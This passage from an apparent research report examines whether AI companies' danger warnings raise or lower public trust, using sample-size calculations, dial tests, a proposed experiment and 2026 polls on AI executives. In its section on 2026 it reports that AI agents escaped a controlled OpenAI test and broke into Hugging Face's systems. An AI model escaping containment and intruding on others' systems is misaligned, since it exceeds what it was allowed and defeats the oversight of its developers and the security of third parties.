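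people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect size)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 390, because doubling the effect divides the required number by four.

Nikolova and Angrisani had about 745 people in each group. That was more than enough to detect the effects they found, but it would have given them only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. If prior exposure to a well-known warning shrinks the measurable effect from 0.1 to 0.06, each group needs about 4,360 people.

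Researchers who ask about trust both before and after the message can adjust for each person's initial trust. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment cuts the number of people needed by about half, to 800 per group for detecting an effect of 0.1. However, asking twice can distort the answers, because some people will guess the purpose of the study and others will repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

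### Dial tests

In a dial test, people turn a dial or move an on-screen slider to show how they feel as they watch a video. A computer records the settings every second or so and draws the average as a line beneath the video. Campaigns have long tested political speeches this way, and the dial tests of 2026 used messages about AI.

The method shows which sentence viewers react to, which questions asked at the end cannot show. A developer might learn that viewers accept "our tests found a danger" but lose patience with "so we are releasing it to selected partners".

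In a dial test, viewers turn a dial while watching a video, usually to show how much they like or agree with what they hear. Their ratings therefore mix agreement with the message, liking for the speaker and trust. Viewers may turn the dial down at a frightening sentence because they dislike the news, and still think better of the person who told them. The test also ends when the video does, so it can't show whether an effect lasts. To find out whether a sentence affects trust, researchers would have to show some people a version without it and ask everyone about trust afterwards, preferably a few days later.

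### Taking advice

Behaviour is often more convincing evidence of trust than a survey answer because it can have consequences for the person. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, measured both. They asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and smoking tobacco, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures had a typical error of 5% and the other's 20%. For 16 activities, the students saw the true risk after each estimate, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate. For another 16, they made their estimates without being shown the true risk.

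The researchers measured revealed trust by how close the students' estimates were to each adviser's figures, and stated trust by asking for ratings at the end. On both measures, 0.5 meant equal trust in the two advisers and a higher number meant more trust in the better one. Revealed trust averaged 0.61 when the agency was the better adviser and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. The students favoured the better adviser less in their stated trust, which averaged 0.57 and 0.55 respectively.

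The students may have relied on an intuition that they could not fully put into words. Or the ratings may have been a worse measure, since each student made 16 estimates but gave only five ratings of each adviser, from memory. Twyman and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, but they concluded that questionnaires can mislead researchers about whom people trust.

The two measures differed only slightly and both favoured the same adviser, so the experiment doesn't show that surveys are worthless. Stated trust and behaviour diverged more in the road-salting experiment, where the forecasts students trusted most were the ones they followed least. Even 0.61 was too low, because an adviser whose errors are a quarter as large deserves about 16 times the weight, or roughly 0.94 on a scale like this one.

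The students also placed more trust in advisers who shared their values, whichever adviser was more accurate. If the same holds for AI developers, a record of accurate warnings would help a company earn trust, but people who think it cares about the wrong things would still trust it less than others do.

Researchers could measure advice taking with AI warnings in the same way. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can help terrorists. She then reads that the developer puts the chance at 40%, and she changes her estimate to 25%. The weight she gives to the developer's advice is

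(25 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.5

A weight of 0 would mean that Ruth ignored the developer's figure, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it. The weight measures only whether she believes what the developer says about the danger. To find out whether she trusts the developer to contain the danger, researchers would need to give her another choice, such as whether to let it release the model without an outside inspection. Sales would be a poor measure of trust, because Ruth uses the developer's chatbot every day even though she distrusts the developer.

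### An experiment on AI warnings

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to receive a warning from an AI developer or evaluator, varied what happened next, and measured trust in the organisation that issued it. A single experiment could vary the outcome, as the nuclear plant experiment did, measure trust in AI companies, as the Singapore experiment did, and vary the emphasis on risk, as the German one did.

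Participants would first read a short profile of a fictional developer or evaluator and say how much they trust it. They would then read a news story about a test of whether the developer's new model can help people make pathogens, and a later story about what a university's tests found. Eleven groups would read different versions.

| Who speaks | What it says | What the university finds | Number of groups |
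|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model is dangerous | Danger, no danger or no clear answer | 3 |
| Developer | The model is safe | Danger, no danger or no clear answer | 3 |
| Evaluator | The model is dangerous | Danger, no danger or no clear answer | 3 |
| Nobody | Nothing about danger | Nothing | 2, one for each organisation |

In every version, the developer would release the model on the same day with the same safeguards. Only the wording and the outcome would differ, so participants could not be rewarding a shutdown, as they may have been in the nuclear plant experiment. The versions with no clear answer matter because many real AI warnings end that way.

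After the stories, participants would rate their trust in the organisation from 1 to 7, then answer separate questions about its honesty, its competence and whether it puts safety over profits. The researchers would also ask how dangerous participants think the model is, why they think the organisation gave the warning and whether they think the warning turned out to be right. The researchers need the last question to distinguish people who forgave a false alarm from people who did not notice that it was false.

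A week later, the same organisation would warn about another model and give a probability. Participants would estimate the danger before and after reading the warning. This would show whether the earlier outcome changed how much weight they give the organisation's advice.

With 800 people in each group, the experiment would need 8,800 in total. It could detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on trust if the ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.7. If 80% of participants returned a week later, it could detect an effect of about 0.16 on the weight they give to advice. A pilot study should check the assumed correlation.

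The main theories predict different results.

| Theory | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Trust is easier to lose than to gain | A false alarm lowers trust in the developer by more than a hit raises it |
| People value caution and openness more than accuracy | Trust in the developer is higher after a false alarm than after a correct all-clear |
| People believe speakers who argue against their own interest | With no clear answer, a warning raises trust in the developer more than in the evaluator |
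| People see developers' warnings as marketing | With no clear answer, a warning raises trust in the evaluator but not in the developer |
| Earlier attitudes shape the response to news | The same story raises trust among people who trusted the organisation at the start and lowers it among those who did not |
| Cry-wolf effect | People give the second warning less weight after a false alarm than after a hit |

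Some of these predictions could all be true. A false alarm might raise trust in the developer and still make people give its next warning less weight, if they had decided that the developer means well but judges badly. Two of the predictions conflict, since a warning cannot help the developer both more and less than the evaluator. If AI resembles nuclear power, it should be easy to find out whether a false alarm or a correct all-clear raises trust more. If the effects of caution and correctness in the nuclear plant experiment add up, a false alarm should raise trust by 1.12 points more than a correct all-clear (1.32 − 0.20).

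Participants have no history with a fictitious company, so they might react quite differently to warnings from a real developer that they resent or whose chatbot they love. Researchers could check this by showing a real warning to a random half of a panel on the day it appears and asking the whole panel before and after how much they trust the developer. They could not choose the outcome of a real warning, but if it changed trust about as much as the invented warning with no clear outcome, there would be more reason to believe the results for the invented outcomes.

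## Trust in AI companies in 2026, when warnings were followed by incidents

An AI developer builds the models it warns about, so harm that follows a warning shows that the developer was right but also gives people reason to doubt that it was careful. A hit can therefore lower trust in a developer, whereas a tornado that arrives as forecast shows people only that the weather service was right. The managers in the nuclear plant experiment had the same double role as AI developers, and a disclosed hit raised trust less than a disclosed false alarm did.

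Suppose Ruth, the survey respondent, thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's warnings are well founded and, separately, a 50% chance that it handles its models with care. Then one of its models breaks into another company. She thinks such a break-in is three times as likely if the warnings are well founded, so her confidence in them rises to 75%. She also thinks it is four times as likely if the developer is careless, so her confidence in its care falls to 20%. If a pollster asked her a single question about trust and she averaged the two, her answer would fall only from 50% to 47.5%, even though both of her beliefs had changed a good deal.

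The evidence in this section is about AI companies, not other hazards, but it comes from polls, focus groups and opinion pieces.

### From the spring warnings to the September calls for a slowdown

In March 2026 Axios collected recent remarks by the heads of AI companies. Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out huge numbers of white-collar jobs, and said he could not rule out that Anthropic's model Claude was conscious. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, had predicted extreme disruption to society. Most of these remarks were about jobs and politics, so they are warnings only in a loose sense. Anthropic gave a stricter kind of warning in April, when it decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

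In July, AI agents escaped from a controlled OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times. The April warning was about a different developer's model, so whether people see the break-in as confirming it depends on whether they judge each company's warnings separately or the whole industry's together.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger AI poses to humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, echoed his concern and put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei then called for AI developers to slow down, and Altman agreed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown.

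Far fewer people may have noticed the break-in. Most participants in a set of focus groups that August had not heard of it.

### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, first on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

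The July script argued that people should worry about future catastrophes because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies that make the technology, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the three names with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. It reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure. Participants stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

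A likely reason is that accepting the August argument requires less trust. A listener only has to believe that the break-in happened, whereas accepting the July argument means taking Altman's word for the danger. OpenAI itself revealed its agents' part in the break-in, but a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing story, so even someone who thinks Altman exaggerates to sell his products can believe it.

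Other things besides the break-in also changed between the rounds. The August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. OpenAI had also announced between the rounds that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Any of these changes could have made the August groups more receptive. Focus groups are also small, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, so it had reason to welcome one that seemed to work.

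The tests measured persuasion, and Engagious reports what participants thought of the risks and of six proposed policies, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, but not whether they trusted the companies afterwards. A conservative woman who believed in the danger after hearing about the break-in might trust OpenAI less, since its agents had done it. She might also decide that Musk, Altman and Amodei had been right about the danger.

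In July, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A developer that warns of catastrophe to win support for regulation may therefore be risking its reputation for support it could get by talking about jobs and children.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants rejected many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This makes it harder to attribute the conservatives' disbelief in July to too many earlier warnings, because people who discount what AI companies say about danger may discount everything those companies say.

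### Public opinion before and after the break-in

In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% said "not so much", while 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot.

Many of these people must think the leaders are sincere about the danger. About half of Americans thought so in Politico's poll two weeks earlier, while 26% saw marketing. Even if everyone who trusts the leaders belongs to the half who think them sincere, that leaves roughly a quarter of the public who think the leaders mean their warnings and still don't trust them. (The two polls had different samples and slightly different questions, so this is a rough figure.)

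Whether trust fell after July is harder to tell, because the questions that pollsters repeated in 2026 were mostly about AI in general.

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In September it was 53%. The big rise therefore came before the break-in, the resignation and the calls to slow down, and opinion hardly changed in the six months that included them. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the true change since March was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. That is fairly good evidence that not many more people turned against AI over the summer, at least on this question.

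The Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. The Straits Times reports the rise, but chance alone can produce a gap of almost four points between two samples of that size.

Public opinion of AI then improved somewhat. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in a survey of 1–5 October. A month earlier the figures had been 42% and 51%. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the rise in favourable views could be chance, but the fall in unfavourable views probably isn't. During that month, the heads of the largest AI developers asked everyone to slow down. The polls can't show whether these calls caused the improvement,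 because people heard good and bad news about AI in the same weeks, but the improvement counts against the view that each new warning drives the public further away.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring trust in companies, though it covers businesses of all kinds, not just AI developers. In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, the share of people who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, although their trust fell from 41% to 35%. Fortune cited these results on 25 August, so the September warnings cannot explain them.

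| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| Unfavourable view of AI (Navigator) | 51%, about September 2026 | 45%, October 2026 |
| I trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Bentley-Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 |

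Other polls from the autumn provide one-off measures of concern about AI, but these do not show whether people trust its developers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of 2,051 adults interviewed on 16–18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It also reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

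In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH. Executives had warned of both, but only hacking had visibly happened. This fits what Engagious found, although the poll had no earlier reading for comparison and people were worried about hackers long before AI. Even after the break-in, 52% in Quinnipiac's September survey were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

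*How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) said on 21 October that most voters do not trust AI company leaders "to make decisions in society's best interests". On 13 November, YouGov asked instead about trustworthiness "in general", so a difference between the two results would not show that opinion had changed.

Pollsters could use existing data to compare worry about AI companies between people who had followed the calls for a slowdown and people who had not. Reuters/Ipsos asked the same respondents whether they had followed the calls and whether they worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm. Overall, 73% were worried. About 880 respondents had followed the news and 400 had not, so a difference of more than five or six percentage points in the share who were worried would be hard to attribute to chance. The comparison would be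 weak evidence that the calls changed people's views, but it would concern the warning and companies in question.

### Executives who warn and executives who do not

If warnings damage trust, people should have less trust in executives who often warn about AI than in those who seldom do. Two 2026 polls allow a rough comparison.

In August, after the break-in, CNBC and Generation Lab published a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" A majority distrusted all nine executives on the list. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026) covers an earlier poll, which asked 1,566 registered voters on 2–4 May for their views of eight executives. For each executive, more voters had a negative view than a positive one.

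The table combines the May figures with those in Wilkins' article and in Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*.

| Executive | Distrust among people aged 18–34, August | Positive minus negative views among voters, May |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 65% | −3 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 69% | −51 |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX, xAI) | 70% | – |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | about 70% | – |
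| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 71% | −66 |
| Sundar Pichai (Google) | 74% | – |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 76% | −33 |
| Peter Thiel (Palantir) | 79% | – |
| Alex Karp (Palantir) | 81% | – |

The warnings Engagious used in July came from Altman, Musk and Amodei. Average distrust of these three was about 72%, compared with about 70% for Nadella, Huang, Zuckerberg and Pichai. Leaving out Nadella raises the second average to about 72%, and counting Karp among those who warn raises the first to 74%. The young adults in this poll therefore seem to have distrusted both groups about equally, and the choice of who counts as a warner matters more than the gap between them.

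Amodei, who warns more than the others, scored higher than Altman in the May poll but lower in the August one. TechSpot reports August trust scores of 24% for Amodei and 31% for Altman, a gap larger than the roughly four points needed for statistical significance with this sample. The May gap was larger still. The two polls could therefore be used to support opposite claims about how warnings affect trust.

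Part of the contradiction may come from how the polls treated people without an opinion. In the August poll, trust and distrust add up to 100% for each man, so the published results don't include "don't know" answers. A 19-year-old who had never heard of Amodei would probably have chosen "don't trust". In a score that subtracts negative views from positive ones, people without an opinion pull the result towards zero. Suppose three-quarters of those with an opinion of either man dislike him and the rest like him. If everyone has an opinion of Altman but only 60% have one of Amodei, their scores are −50 and −30. That gap is close to the real one in May, but in this example it exists only because Altman is better known.

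Several other things spoil the comparison:

- The polls asked different people. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen most among the young, and Euronews (2026) reports from a Pew survey that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority of that age group since Pew began asking.
- People judge these men on more than AI. Common Dreams (2026) mentions that Meta had recently been ordered to pay nearly $1 billion over harm to children and teenagers. Microsoft sells office software that people have used for decades.
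- Popular products may rub off on their makers. Altman came second on trust in August, within weeks of the news that his company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, perhaps because so many young people use ChatGPT.
- Hardly anyone is purely a warner. Altman signed the statement on extinction in 2023 and mocked Anthropic's fear-based marketing in 2026.

British polling gives some support to the idea that products affect how people see AI companies. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* describes a survey in which 41% of daily AI users viewed AI companies favourably and 34% unfavourably, while 76% of people who never use AI viewed them unfavourably. Using AI could make people like the companies that make it, or people who already like those companies may be more willing to use it.

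Comparing companies is no more conclusive. In the May poll, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively by an average of 20 points, and viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively by 20 to 42 points. The second group includes both Anthropic, which frequently warns about AI dangers, and Meta, whose chief executive dismisses such warnings. Asked which of the eight they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters chose none or were unsure, and Google led with 10%.

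### Does a company harm itself by naming its own danger?

Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, says airlines learned long ago to keep danger out of their advertising. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am nevertheless ran a campaign in the 1980s that stressed its security at a time of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, says this finally persuaded the industry to stop calling itself safe.

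Gioino thinks Amodei is making a mistake that the airlines stopped making. Anthropic opened a television advertisement with a burning house, then showed rows of tombstones and asked whether AI can be trusted. Altman said he at first thought it was satire. Gioino accepts that such frankness appeals to engineers, investors and corporate customers, who see it as diligence. But she thinks the general public remembers only that AI companies, including Anthropic, are bringing about a grim future.

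The Lockerbie example is instead a good reason for a company not to promise safety. Pan Am told passengers that it was safe, and then a bomb killed 270 people. In signal detection theory, that is closer to a miss than to a hit, and the experiments on hazard managers suggest that it would cause a heavy loss of trust. The example is weak evidence about companies that announce a danger, because no airline in Gioino's account told passengers that its planes might crash. Airlines can also leave safety out of their advertisements because the law requires them to explain it on board.

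Gioino's argument is also about what people associate with a company, which is different from whether they trust it. A passenger may dislike an airline that reminds her of crashes and still believe what it tells her about the emergency exits.

Axios had reported similar complaints in March. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", and several of those executives privately feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. Axios described fear of AI as largely American, citing a 2025 Stanford report in which over 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, against 39% of Americans. American executives' warnings could explain this gap, but so could differences in the press, in government and in how fast people's incomes have grown. In the same article, however, Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said that some executives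 are genuinely concerned, and that their honesty could partly make up for weak regulation.

Amodei replied in an August social media post, quoted by Common Dreams, that the public's view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that the causes "go back decades". He did not think a publicity campaign would help, but said "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might. Gioino reports that Amodei denied executives' comments about risk were to blame, and faulted the industry for not yet delivering the benefits it had promised.

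He has an obvious interest in this explanation, since it clears him, but it has some support. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found a net score of −14 for trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly, better than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores. Suspicion of the companies' motives was also widespread before the break-in. In a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that large majorities thought AI companies encouraged the use of AI to gain power and to replace workers, while smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance medicine or make life easier. In Quinnipiac's March survey, only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were leading the development of AI.

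Zuckerberg is the best evidence that Amodei is at least partly right, because his case suggests that an executive whom people already distrust cannot win them over just by sounding cheerful. In August he published a long essay that rejected predictions of mass unemployment and promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". Yet 71% of young adults distrusted him on AI, and his score among voters in May, before the essay, was the worst of the four that Veleonis published. Russell Brandom, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, wrote that Zuckerberg's lack of worry made him more worried.

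But old distrust cannot be the whole explanation. In Britain, 59% of people had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies and 50% of Big Tech, so either people have additional reasons to dislike AI companies or the old distrust affects those companies more. (Morning Consult found the reverse order, but it asked Americans a narrower question about using AI responsibly.) Distrust that goes back decades also cannot easily explain a change within a year, such as the ten-point fall in trust among young Americans in the Bentley-Gallup survey.

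Warnings do not explain that change well either. Bentley-Gallup's measure of trust improved from 2023 to 2025, even though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed the statement on extinction and kept talking about danger. Fear for jobs is a more obvious candidate. In the same survey, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year, and among adults under 30 it rose from 62% to 75%. Executives' predictions of unemployment may have contributed to this, so the critics could be right that Amodei's words did damage, but the cause would be his predictions about jobs rather than his warnings about danger.

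In the 2026 polls, executives who seldom warned about AI were trusted hardly more than those who warned often, which is enough to reject the claim that executives need only stop warning to win trust. The polls cannot show whether Anthropic in particular gained or lost trust by its warnings, because none surveyed the same people before and after one.
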